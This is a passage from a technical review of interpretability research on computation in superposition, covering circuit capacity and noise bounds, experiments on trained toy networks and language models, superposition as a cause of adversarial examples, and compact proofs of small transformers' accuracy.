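The 2024 version used a different embedding, which gave each circuit a random subspace of the host's activations. Its noise estimate for one layer agrees with the corrected one up to logarithmic factors. The mistake was in tracking how noise carries over from each layer to the next, because with that embedding the errors compound too fast for a deep network to work. The new embedding restricts each circuit to a few neurons, which means few neurons are active on any input.

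The main conclusion survived. The number of circuits that fit grows with the number of weights in a layer, d², and not with the number of neurons. The counting argument that limits Adler and Shavit's networks applies here too, since T circuits have about Tw² weights per layer and the host has only d² in which to record them. The corrected capacity, ignoring logarithms, is

$$T_{\max} \approx \frac{d^2}{z^2w^2},$$

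compared with $d^2/(zw^2)$ in the first version. The extra factor of z comes from asking for a small error on every combination of active circuits.

For the example, the formula gives about 111,000 circuits, 22 times as many as the network holds, because it leaves out logarithms and constants.

### A hard bound and an estimate

Any two circuits share at most one neuron in a block, so an active circuit can add at most 1/S to the readout of another. The overlap error is therefore at most z/S for any choice of z active circuits.

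A large S makes the bound tight, but S cannot be chosen freely. Each circuit uses S(S − 1) ordered pairs of neurons in a block, and no two circuits can use the same pair, so

$$T\,S(S-1) \le \frac{d}{w}\Big(\frac{d}{w}-1\Big).$$

In the example this limits S to 14, with a worst overlap of 3/14, or 0.21. The designers' prime-number method does not reach that limit. For 5,000 circuits it gives S = 7, which only guarantees an overlap below 0.43. The typical error is 0.055 for both values of S, because S cancels out of it. With S = 7, about 700 of the inactive circuits share a neuron with an active one and pick up at least a seventh of its signal, and the rest pick up nothing.

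The propagation error has no such bound. The designers treat it as normally distributed, because it is the sum of small contributions from many circuits, and estimate its maximum over all inputs. There are z times $\binom{T}{z}$ ways to choose the active set and a circuit within it, about 6 × 10¹⁰ in the example. The largest of that many independent normal draws is about seven standard deviations. On this estimate, the worst error is 0.86 at layer 2 and 2.3 at layer 8, so for some inputs the noise would exceed the signal.

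If the worst error at layer 8 must instead stay below 1/2, the same estimate gives a limit of about 350 circuits. A host network of this width could give 1,000 circuits their own neurons, with no cross-talk. With eight layers, ten-neuron circuits and three circuits active at once, only at a width of about 40,000 does superposition start to fit more circuits than giving each its own neurons. Constant factors could make that figure much larger or smaller.

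The draws are not independent, as the designers acknowledge, because every input uses the same embedding. To leading order, the noise in circuit t is a sum of one contribution from each active circuit, so the 6 × 10¹⁰ cases reuse about 25 million contributions, one for each ordered pair of circuits. This kind of dependence lowers the maximum. *The Ball and the Box* works out a similar effect exactly for a single layer that computes every pairwise AND from features with random directions. When very few features are active, getting every output right with high probability takes half the width needed to bring the expected number of errors close to zero. This is because errors that share inputs occur together, so a few cases with many errors make up most of the average count.

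Noise also gets worse when the terms within a single sum are correlated, because they add up instead of partly cancelling. The designers found that two circuits must not keep sharing neurons from one layer to the next, so they reshuffle the neuron assignments at each layer. They also note that circuits doing similar things can produce errors in the same direction.

For weights built by hand, the pairwise structure may make it possible to replace the estimate with a bound. One could compute how strongly each circuit can disturb each other circuit through the inactive ones, then add the z largest disturbances for each circuit. Like the coherence bound for stored features, this bound would cover every set of active circuits. It would also have to account for neurons that the noise switches on.

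### The assumptions as contract clauses

In a contract for one of these circuits, the context is the state of the other T − 1 circuits. The framework bounds the circuit's error only if several conditions hold.

No more than z circuits may be active. This condition on the context has the same form as the sparsity limit on features, except that it must hold at every layer.

When a circuit is inactive, small errors in its activations at one layer must still leave its activations at the next layer at zero. Everything else depends on this condition, because it keeps the neurons of inactive circuits off. Anyone can check it for a single circuit from its own weights and biases. But a guarantee for one circuit requires all the others to meet the condition, since a single circuit that responds to small errors turns on neurons that other circuits share.

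An active circuit must not amplify its own errors relative to its signal, or even a tiny error would eventually swamp the output of a deep circuit. This too is a property of a single circuit, and the designers say it need only hold on average over several layers. A circuit with few layers can violate it to some extent.

The June 2025 version also assumed that the weights of different circuits are unrelated. That assumption failed the first test and was replaced by a requirement that all circuits in a layer have the same biases. Rescaling the circuits can usually make their biases equal, but this can require up to twice the circuit width.

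A circuit can pass the noise test alone but fail it when it shares neurons with other circuits. In the 2025 calculation, each inactive circuit separately keeps its contribution to a host neuron at or below zero, so the total is also at or below zero. But an inactive circuit with zero activations can push a neuron below zero only through a bias, and a host neuron has just one bias, however many circuits use it. Leaks in several of those circuits therefore add up against the single threshold that this bias sets.

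The framework also treats circuits as independent computations running in parallel. Its designers expect that circuits could take each other's outputs as inputs, but warn that the capacity result might not carry over directly. If circuits were connected this way, the number active at each layer would depend on what the earlier layers computed.

### A test with rotating vectors

In December 2025 the designers built such a network by hand. Each circuit rotates a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle at every layer, five times in all, but only if its on-indicator is 1 rather than 0. Plain rotations violate the noise clause, because a small wrong input gives a small wrong output. The on-indicator fixes this by shifting both coordinates up enough to pass through a ReLU when it is 1, and leaving them below the ReLU's threshold when it is 0.

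Each on-indicator takes two neurons, which together form a step function that maps any value below 1/4 to 0 and any value above 3/4 to 1. With a single ReLU, an error in the indicator would double at every layer. The two coordinates take two more neurons, so w = 4.

These circuits all contain the same on-indicator mechanism, so their weights are strongly related. The designers had to split the weights into an average over all circuits and a remainder for each circuit, and embed the two parts differently. For three active circuits, their formula for this embedding gives a mean squared propagation error about six times larger than the simple formula above does. They guessed the form of one term and found deviations of up to 50 per cent when they checked it numerically.

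The main experiment had d = 1,000, S = 6 and T = 557, the most circuits that the prime-number method could place. This gave 2.2 circuit neurons per host neuron. An error of 1 in the rotated vector is as bad as always guessing the average answer.

| Active circuits | Rotations for which the average circuit beats guessing | Rotations for which every tested circuit beats guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
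| 2 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 3 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The designers tested all 557 cases with one active circuit. With three active, they tested a random sample of 55,700 of the roughly 29 million possible sets, so the true worst case may be worse than the one they saw.

The predictions matched the measurements when errors were small, as at the first layer with one active circuit. As predicted, the on-indicators of active circuits had no error in the early layers, and inactive circuits had smaller errors in their rotated vectors than active ones. Deeper in the network, the predicted errors were far too low. For one active circuit, the designers' formula gives a typical error of about 0.17 at the fifth rotation, but the measured error had already passed 1 by then.

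The cause was the formula's false assumption that noise never switches on a neuron that no active circuit is using. In the experiment, noise switched on some of these neurons, which let through more noise, which switched on more neurons. The designers call this a seizure and think it starts in the on-indicators of inactive circuits.

The hard bound shows why those indicators are vulnerable. With S = 6, one active circuit can raise an inactive indicator by at most 1/6, which the step function removes because it is below the threshold of 1/4. Two active circuits can raise it by 1/3, which is above the threshold. Each host neuron also serves about 13 circuits, so small leaks in several of them can activate it even when each is below its own limit.

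According to the designers, the framework works when T(w/d)² is below about 0.004. This can be rewritten as a limit on how far the circuits can be in superposition:

$$\frac{Tw}{d} < 0.004\,\frac{d}{w}.$$

At d = 1,000 and w = 4 the right side is exactly 1, which corresponds to 250 circuits, the number that would fit if each had its own neurons. The formulas were therefore reliable only when the network held no more circuits than it could without superposition. In a host 1,000 times as wide as its circuits, as in this section's example, the same limit would allow 4,000 circuits, four times as many as would fit separately. This assumes the limit also holds for other kinds of circuits and for deeper networks, which nobody has tested.

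Better designs exist for this particular task. The set of active circuits stays the same throughout, so the network could store the on-indicators at the start and copy them unchanged, which would prevent the seizures. The designers chose not to do this because they wanted to test a general method, and they expect real networks to select circuits during the computation. Error-correction layers like those of Hänni and colleagues would also help, but only for the on-indicators, unless the designers restricted the vectors to a fixed list of angles.

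### Removing the noise altogether

*Ping pong computation in superposition* (Gibson, 2025) gives a construction that has no error when exactly one circuit is active. Each layer is divided into blocks, and each circuit is identified by a pair of blocks, i and j. The circuit's activation starts in block i, moves to block j in the next layer, and keeps alternating between the two. Each pair of blocks has its own connecting weights, so a network with B blocks can hold about B² circuits. The network also carries a label for the active circuit's two blocks, and uses it to apply a huge negative bias to every block except the one that should be active. This bias turns off all the neurons in the other blocks, so nothing can leak.

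As a contract, this construction has ε = 0, but it applies only when every other circuit is inactive. Gibson says it does not directly extend to more than one active circuit. It also needs extra layers to load the input into the right block and unload the result, and extra neurons for the labels.

Gibson doubts the value of any construction that tolerates noise in intermediate layers, because neural networks can strongly amplify small changes, making the constant factors large and hard to calculate. *Ping pong computation in superposition* proposes looking instead for networks that work perfectly with some probability and otherwise fail completely. The rotation network supports the concern about constants, since it failed in practice at a size where its noise was manageable in theory.

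### Do trained networks share circuits this way?

The framework predicts that circuits in superposition over several layers of a trained network should each use only a small share of the neurons, because any neuron that passes a circuit's signal also passes noise. One of the framework's designers tested this by training toy networks with one computing layer. Each circuit connected to only a few neurons when the inputs contained noise, imitating a later layer, but not when the noise was absent. The designer describes these results as preliminary, and the training minimised squared error, which gives networks little reason to keep circuits apart.

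*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a sparse code in a one-layer network trained to minimise the fourth power of the error. Shi and colleagues report that each feature uses 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons. Since the choice of loss can produce a sparse code, finding one in a trained network is weak evidence that it arose as protection against noise from earlier layers. The paper leaves open whether superposition still arises with several layers, and whether anything like an error-correction layer would appear.

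In the language model GPT-2, about 20 per cent of the neurons in these layers are active at a time, far more than the construction would use. The construction's low rate is not a prediction. Two ReLUs can still suppress noise when both are on, because they can combine into a function that is flat below 0 and above 1.

No larger multi-layer test seems to have followed the rotation network. *Comp-In-Sup*, an index of posts on computation in superposition, lists four posts from 2026, and none of them reports such a test. In July 2026 two of the network's designers studied a simpler problem, how a single layer memorises arbitrary facts. They trained small networks to map pairs of tokens to random labels and found that the number of facts stored grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Their hand-coded weights scaled in the same way but stored about a tenth as many facts when the required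 accuracy was 90 per cent. Trained networks therefore store information more efficiently than the designs that researchers understand, at least within one layer.

It is unclear how many separate circuits a language model needs. Facts with the same answer can share neurons, so a model that knows both the capital of France and the location of the Eiffel Tower may use one circuit for every fact whose answer is "Paris". Lookups may also take only a layer or two, which gives errors few layers in which to build up. One designer reports early results from splitting the weights of GPT-2 Small into independent pieces, in which a layer rarely had more of the simplest pieces than neurons. If this holds, Tw/d may be close to 1 in such models, and the noise returning from inactive circuits would be about as small as the original leak.

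## How much cross-talk do trained networks have, and can it be provoked?

The guarantees above mostly concern designed or random weights, whereas training adjusts weights to lower an average loss. Researchers first studied trained weights in networks small enough to inspect completely.

### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

In 2025 Braun and colleagues introduced a test case with 100 inputs and 50 ReLU neurons. In each example, most inputs were zero, and the others took random values between −1 and 1. The network had to output $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for every input. A direct path around the neurons supplied the $x_i$ terms, so the neurons only had to compute the ReLU terms.

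One neuron can compute one ReLU exactly, so 50 neurons can handle half the inputs and ignore the rest. An ignored input has an average squared error of $\tfrac12\int_0^1 x^2\,dx = 1/6$ when it is active, so the average over all inputs is 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network had a lower error, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the improvement to the direct path. That path carried the inputs along 100 random directions in 1,000 dimensions. The directions overlap slightly, so each output also received a little of every other active input. The neurons therefore had to fit

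$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx ,$$

where the matrix M contains the overlaps with their signs reversed. When the researchers set M to zero, the network did no better than 0.083 on sparse inputs. A network that they trained with M and then retrained without it went straight back to that level. With random matrices in place of M, the loss fell as the entries grew to a standard deviation of about 0.03, then rose again. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by 0.032, so the original set-up happened to have close to the most helpful amount of mixing.

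The evidence that the improvement came from M is good, but the mechanism is only partly clear. The neurons mostly used the 50 or so directions that M strengthens, and a network built by hand from M alone also beat 0.083, though by less than the trained one. Shi and colleagues point out that the results come from single runs and have no error bars.

*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* removed the direct path, so any improvement had to come from the neurons. Training on squared error gave the obvious solution, which handles half of the inputs and ignores the rest. Training on the fourth power of the error spread the error almost evenly over all 100 inputs, as did every other exponent tried between 2.5 and 8. The best solution without superposition had a fourth-power loss 26 times higher than that of the network trained on it.

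In the fourth-power network, each input activates its own small set of neurons, and the sets overlap. To check that these sets identify the inputs, the researchers moved one input's neuron values onto the neurons of another input whose set was the same size. The network's strongest output switched to the second input every time.

They also tested how much the choice of sets matters by reducing the network to its list of sets and three adjustable numbers. This simplified network had 1.13 times the original's loss with the learned sets, 1.90 times with random sets, and 1.12 times with sets designed to have small, even overlaps. The learned sets were therefore about as good as the designed ones at limiting cross-talk.

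Some cross-talk remained, and training reduced its effect by shrinking the outputs, as in the least-squares readouts discussed earlier. Shi and colleagues report that an output rises by only about 0.81 on average for each unit it should rise. Language models aren't trained to minimise squared error or fourth-power error, so these experiments don't show which kind of solution those models contain.

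### How trained networks compute ANDs

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks to compute the AND of every pair of inputs, a problem that Hänni and colleagues had solved by construction. The main experiments used 1,000 neurons for the 4,950 pairs of 100 inputs, with three inputs active at a time. The inputs were not in superposition, and the final linear layer that read off the results had as many weights as it needed.

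Training did not find the sparse design, in which each neuron connects to a small random subset of inputs. Every neuron had a sizeable weight from every input, and that weight took one of two values, typically 0.1 or −0.25. For any pair of inputs, this sorts the neurons into four groups. With a bias of 0.05 and no other input active, their outputs are:

| Active members of the pair | Both weights 0.1 | First 0.1, second −0.25 | First −0.25, second 0.1 | Both weights −0.25 |
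|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last columns, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by 4 gives exactly the AND. This readout resembles the one for random weights described earlier, and Newgas estimates that the variance of its error also grows like s²/d.

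Any third active input changes the input to every neuron, adding 0.1 to most and subtracting 0.25 from the rest. In the sparse design, a third input reaches only a few of the neurons that a pair shares, so a proof can count them. In the trained network, a proof would have to show that the disturbances cancel across the whole layer. With ten or more active inputs, training often failed to produce any circuit for AND. In one common failure, the output was 0.4 when one member of the pair was active and 0.8 when both were.

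The networks are too small to show that training avoids the sparse design in general. That design connects each neuron to a fraction log²F/√d of the inputs, where F is the number of inputs and d is the number of neurons. With 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the fraction is 0.67 (using natural logarithms), so the design would not be sparse at this size.

Other small networks do contain something like the output channels of Adler and Shavit. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained a network with 16 inputs and 16 neurons to detect whether any of eight ANDs was true, with each input belonging to one AND. Inputs 3 and 11 were paired in one AND, and both had positive weights to the same six neurons. Inputs 3 and 4 belonged to different ANDs and shared only two such neurons. When inputs 3 and 4 were active together, those two neurons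 produced a false signal, which another neuron with a negative output weight helped to cancel.

This structure was regular enough that the researchers could read the formula from the weights. For each input, they found the other input whose weights were most similar in absolute size and guessed that the two formed a pair. Once a network had enough training data to learn its formula, this method recovered nearly all the pairs.

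The trained network shared neurons among the eight ANDs, although its sixteen neurons were enough to give each AND two of its own. Adler and colleagues suggest that overlapping arrangements greatly outnumber separate ones, so training is more likely to reach one of them. Newgas found that the circuit was still dense with 4,950 neurons, enough for one per pair of inputs. So a layer with enough neurons for separate circuits can have as much overlap as a crowded one, and an analyst cannot assume that its circuits are separate.

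In trained networks with layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons computing ANDs of four inputs, training errors began when the number of ANDs reached the number of neurons. This is compatible with the much higher capacity of Adler and Shavit's design, which is an advantage only in far wider layers.

### Interference weights in a language model

Nobody can list the features of a real language model in advance, so researchers look for signs of overlap in its weights. When Olah and colleagues trained two toy networks from different random starting points, the useful weights agreed but the interference weights, which come only from overlap, did not. In one network with very rare features, they noticed that no interference weight exceeded a certain size. The coherence bound requires such a cap, but Olah and colleagues mention it only as an observation about that toy network.

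Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for the same thing in a one-layer model trained on text. The model has 2.9 million parameters, and its 4,096 tokens, the word pieces it reads and predicts, share 256 dimensions. They replaced its neurons with 4,096 more interpretable features, then multiplied out the matrices to get an explicit weight for every connection between tokens, positions, features and predictions. There are about 331 million of these, which they call virtual weights.

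For example, the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN" in the word ACETYLCHOLINE. But the largest weight on the direct path from "IN" to the predictions favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The other paths through the model outweigh it, so it affects the predictions about a thousandth as much as the most influential weights from "IN" do.

This is one of the closest things to a direct measurement of cross-talk in trained language models. The tokens at both ends of the connection are known exactly, so a faulty method of finding features cannot explain it. Incomplete training might explain part of it, since the model's loss was still falling when training stopped.

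The researchers then measured how much each weight changes the predictions and whether it raises or lowers the loss. A weight's size was a poor predictor of either. Deleting the 70 per cent of weights with the least effect on the predictions raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, compared with a training loss of about 3.3. Deleting 85 per cent raised it by less than 0.1. Some weights raised the loss, but in a sample of 1,111 weights, the most influential of those that lowered it had at least ten times as much effect as any that raised it.

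These results are less reassuring for a proof than they look, because every measurement is an average over ordinary text. An average increase of 0.01 nats could come from an increase of 10 nats on one token in a thousand. The weight towards "utions" has little effect because other paths usually outweigh it, but a guarantee covering every context would have to include inputs on which they don't. Deleting the weak connections doesn't isolate a small circuit either. Almost half of a larger random sample of weights improved the loss on average, so tens of millions of useful connections would remain even if every other connection were removed. Turner and colleagues think a different choice of features might give a sparser picture.

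### Activation plateaus

A network that corrects errors should be insensitive to small changes in its activations. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes this behaviour in trained language models. The paper interpolates between the activations that two prompts produce after the first layer and tracks the model's output. The output typically changed at a single boundary between two stable regions, even though hundreds or thousands of neurons switched on or off along the way. Models with random weights had no stable regions, and the boundaries became sharper with training and with model size.

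Plateaus like these are weak evidence of error correction, because a network could be insensitive to small changes for other reasons. For instance, similar texts usually have similar continuations, and a model that has learned this will give similar outputs for nearby activations. Error correction in superposition should be more selective, removing small errors spread over many features but preserving a real change in one feature. The network should therefore respond more to a push along a feature direction than to an equally large push along a mixture of feature directions.

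In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated early-layer activations towards chosen directions, keeping their length fixed, in six language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured how far they had to rotate an activation before the activation near the end of the model changed by a set amount. Their candidate feature directions included differences between average activations for sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home".

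For a pair of directions, let u and v be the two components of a push that just reaches the set amount, and let $u_1$ and $v_1$ be the sizes needed along each direction alone. The researchers fitted the exponent p in

$$\left(\frac{u}{u_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{v}{v_1}\right)^p = 1 .$$

If the exponent p is 2, the response is a quadratic form, which can single out at most d directions and so cannot favour all the features in a layer with superposition. An exponent above 2 means that the network responds less to mixtures. The fitted exponent was about 2.3 for directions built from contrasting sentences. It was lower, but still above 2, for directions from sparse autoencoders and directions an optimiser had chosen for their large effect. It was about 2 for random directions and for the main axes of variation in the activations.

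The effect has the predicted sign, but it is small. If the network is equally sensitive to two directions, an exponent of 2.3 means that an even mixture has to be only about 5 per cent larger than a push along one of them to have the same effect. If only the larger component mattered, the mixture would have to be 41 per cent larger. Inexact candidate directions may be hiding some of the effect. In a toy model with known features, the exponent fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the directions away from the true ones. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim say they cannot confirm or rule out feature-specific error correction without knowing a model's true features.

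More recent work suggests the same. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, followed curves of activations through a model's layers. They found separate basins, regions into which the layers pull nearby activations, along directions with a recognisable meaning. They then steered models from one language to another by adding a direction to the activations. This worked significantly better when they adjusted the strength of each addition to carry the activation into the next basin than when they used a fixed strength.

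A basin could provide half of a contract by guaranteeing a stable output as long as the total disturbance leaves the activation inside the basin. To use this guarantee, a proof would need the basin's size in every direction and a limit on cross-talk that fits within that size. The experiments do not supply this limit because they measure responses to perturbations that researchers chose.

### Many small overlaps at once

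An adversary can get round a limit on the number of active features by changing a very large number of features very slightly.

The layer from the earlier worked example, with 4,096 neurons and 65,536 features, shows how effective this can be. Suppose an adversary may change every feature value, as long as the whole list of changes has length at most η. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best attack on one readout changes each feature in proportion to its overlap with that readout. The readout then moves by η times the square root of the sum of the squared overlaps, which is

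$$\eta\sqrt{\frac{65{,}535}{4{,}096}} \approx 4\eta .$$

A change of length 1/8 is therefore enough to make an absent feature read as 1/2, and it typically changes each feature by about 0.0005. The nine fully active features that forced a false reading earlier form a vector of length 3, which is 24 times as long.

A contract that allows at most s nonzero features excludes this attack only by assumption. To cover such inputs, the contract would also have to limit the combined length of the tiny feature values. In this layer, each 0.01 of allowed length would add 0.04 to ε.

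Whether an adversary can mount this attack on a real network depends on what they control. They can change the input's pixels or words, but earlier layers determine how those changes affect the features. They can also make tiny changes to pixels but not to words. Most of the evidence comes from images, where researchers have long known of adversarial examples, which are inputs that a classifier gets wrong because of changes too small for a person to notice.

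### Adversarial examples

Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy networks in this way and found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and that this vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. They were reluctant to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks has the same cause.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the experiment in both directions. They trained 30 networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions, varying how often features were active. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped where networks placed features in opposite pairs. Training the networks partly on adversarial examples made them more robust and reduced the number of features they represented per dimension. In the example they examined, it also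 cut the average overlap between features by about half. This is strong evidence that overlap causes vulnerability in these toy networks, where the experimenters know every feature and can control how many overlap.

For ResNet18, an image classifier, they had to rely on indirect measures. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust versions more accurately than those of ordinary ones, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. They also counted the autoencoder features active on 100,000 images. In the last stage of the network, the average was 126 for clean images, 128 for images altered by a single-step attack, and 351 for images altered by a stronger multi-step attack.

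If the counts reflect the network's own features, a contract with a sparsity limit of 200 active features would hold for the average clean image and fail for the average image under the stronger attack. But any unusual activation may take more dictionary features to describe, whether or not an attack caused it. Shi and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the reconstruction results, because the experiments did not rule out other differences between robust and ordinary networks. They also describe work by Bereska and colleagues, who estimated the number of features in a different way and found that it can rise as networks become more robust.

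Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a synthetic classifier whose inputs give evidence for several classes. The correct answer is the class with the most evidence, so the researchers could recompute it after an attack and count only real mistakes. The network squeezes the evidence into fewer dimensions than there are classes, which forces the class directions to overlap. For a linear network, the most efficient attack that turns class j into class k is

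$$\delta \;\propto\; W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j),$$

where $W_e$ is the matrix that compresses the input and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the readout vectors of the two classes. This attack also changes the evidence for every other class whose direction overlaps $w_k - w_j$.

Attacks found by a standard search matched this formula closely, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. This is weak evidence that overlap between classes matters, because gradient searches on a linear network tend to find this direction whether or not the classes overlap. How often attacks transferred between networks is stronger evidence. When the inputs were independent and each network had arranged its classes differently, attacks designed for one network worked on another only 5 per cent of the time. When correlations in the data led the networks to the same arrangement, 98 per cent of the attacks transferred.

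When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the researchers found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts. The class directions were perpendicular, so any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer. This control removes the overlap by widening the layer. As Shi and colleagues note, it does not show how a layer of fixed width with more features than dimensions could avoid the problem.

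The researchers then trained vision transformers on ordinary images, with a narrow layer before the final classification. They measured how well the overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's side effects on classes other than the original and the target. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Correlation between overlaps and side effects | Accuracy on clean images |
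|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 58.7% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 79.0% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.3% |

The link is strongest in the networks that classify worst and nearly vanishes in the network with room for all ten classes. The link can also be strong without a narrow layer. Strong weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the network used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

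Overlap between class directions can't be the whole explanation for adversarial examples in these classifiers. Shi and colleagues report that the classifiers' resistance to attack stayed low and roughly constant as the narrow layer widened, so networks with almost no overlap between classes were about as easy to fool as the others. Features in earlier layers may still overlap, but the main experiments did not measure them. In other theories, the cause is patterns in the data that predict the label but are easy to alter, or the shape of the boundaries between classes. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

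### Worst cases for published circuits

Adversarial examples make a whole network give a wrong answer, and the corresponding test for a circuit is to look for inputs on which it disagrees with the full model. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) did this for published circuits, including one that completes Python docstrings. Each test used a pair of prompts. The circuit ran on the first, and activations from the second replaced those in the rest of the model.

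In the worst case listed for that task, the function's arguments were "context", "user" and "tag", in that order. The documentation had already described the first two, so the next name should have been "tag". The full model predicted "tag", but the circuit's first choice was "result", and "tag" was not among its top three. In another case, the model correctly predicted "found", while the circuit chose "url", an argument the documentation had already described.

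These were normal prompts for the task, without the fine adjustments used in image attacks. The search gives only a lower bound on the worst case, since other inputs might produce larger disagreements.

Cross-talk is one possible cause of such failures, because replacing the rest of the model's activations changes the context in which the circuit runs. A simpler possibility is that the published circuit leaves out parts of the model that contribute to the correct answer on these prompts. To distinguish the two, researchers could add the missing parts back one at a time. If a few of them restored the correct answer, the circuit was incomplete. If the error shrank only gradually as many unrelated parts were added back, cross-talk would be the more likely explanation.

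## How tight are the proofs that researchers have obtained from circuits?

Researchers have used explanations of small trained networks to prove formal guarantees about those networks. Most of these proofs concern a whole network instead of one circuit inside it, but they have the same difficulty as a circuit's contract. Each proof has to put an upper bound on the effect of everything the explanation leaves out, and that bound is usually much larger than the real effect.

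### The largest of four numbers

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) was the first full attempt to turn an explanation of a trained transformer, the type of network behind language models, into proofs about its behaviour. The researchers trained 151 transformers, each from a different random start, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each network has a width of 32, no ReLU neurons and a single attention head, the component that lets a transformer combine information from different positions in its input. On average, the networks are correct on 99.92 per cent of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

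The head gives each position an attention score, which determines how much weight the number there receives. In these networks the score rises by about 1.24 when the number increases by 1, so each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of a number one smaller. The head then copies what it has read to the output, where each of the 64 possible answers gets a score, and the network picks the answer with the highest score. The last of the four numbers also reaches the output along a direct path around the head, but this has little effect.

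Each theorem has the form "this network's accuracy over all possible inputs is at least b". A program computes b from the network's weights, and a separate mathematical argument shows that the program never returns a number above the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The bound therefore holds even if the explanation behind it is wrong, though a bad explanation can make the bound lower or the program slower. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by how much computation the program does.

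Interpretability researchers often test an explanation by ablation. They replace the parts of the network that the explanation does not cover with zeros or average values and check whether the network still works. A proof cannot use these replacements, because the real parts take other values. Gross and colleagues instead use pessimal ablation, which sets every unexplained part to whichever of its possible values hurts the network's performance most. If the answer is still correct, it is also correct for the real values.

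The direct path is a simple example. To find out exactly whether it can make an answer wrong, a program would check all 262,144 combinations of largest number, last number and candidate answer. A faster program finds the worst effect that any last number can have and assumes that effect every time, which takes about 8,000 steps. This guarantees that the direct path never shifts the scores by more than a certain amount, and the proof about the attention head relies on that guarantee.

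The bound b is the share of inputs on which this worst-case reasoning succeeds. With a bound of 0.70, the network is guaranteed to be right on 70 per cent of inputs, and the program can list them. The guarantee doesn't cover the other 30 per cent, although the network gets nearly all of them right.

### What shorter proofs give up

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and ran each of them on all 151 networks. The table gives a selection.

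| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic: check the head and the direct path separately | 2²⁵ | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic: also assume the worst for each part separately | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| The same, without a correction for contradictory worst cases | 2²¹ | 0.349 |
| Approximate the attention scores and the direct path by a few patterns | 2²¹ | 0.610 |
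| Approximate the attention scores without ever multiplying out their error | 2²¹ | 0.316 |
| Approximate the direct path, with a cruder limit on its error | 2²¹ | 0.0000034 |

The cubic proof is so named because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, the number of different tokens that the network can read. It relies on the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average, so a network that is correct on certain simple inputs, which contain at most three different numbers, must also be correct on the inputs that mix them. Testing every input therefore takes about four million times as much computation as the proof, and the proof's guarantee is less than five percentage points lower.

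At this vocabulary size, subcubic proofs reduce the computation by only another factor of 16, and the guarantee falls to 0.70 or lower. The reduction would matter far more for a larger vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens there are 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token inputs, and even a cubic proof has to consider about 10¹⁴ cases. The last strategy in the table gives a vacuous bound, guaranteeing correct answers on about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

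The third and fourth rows differ because separate worst cases can contradict each other. If two terms in a sum both depend on the largest number, a program that minimises each term on its own may take that number to be 60 in one term and 5 in the other, which no input allows. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the average of one term into the other before minimising, and that step alone doubles the guarantee. Similarly, a proof about one circuit allows for contexts that no input can produce if it bounds the influence of each neighbouring circuit separately and adds up the bounds.

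The accuracy of the explanation also affects how tight the guarantee is. Among the sub-cubic proofs that treat the attention scores as a single pattern, the bounds were tighter for networks whose scores were closer to a single pattern, even when the proofs were the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which treats compact proofs as a way of judging any mechanistic explanation, describes tight bounds and short proofs as competing goals. Better understanding can improve both, but in this experiment it did not restore the tightness that the shortest proofs lost.

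### Four small errors multiplied together

The most instructive loss comes from the attention scores. They form a 64 × 64 matrix, with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number that the head might attend to. The network stores this matrix only as four smaller matrices that multiply to produce it.

Almost the whole matrix is a single pattern, in which the attention score rises steadily with the number. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, this pattern has a singular value, a measure of its strength, of about 7,440, and the next strongest has one of about 15. A program can compute with a few leading patterns exactly and quickly. The leftover is the product of what remains of the four matrices. Because only differences between attention scores matter, the program needs an upper limit on the largest difference between two entries in the same row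 of the leftover.

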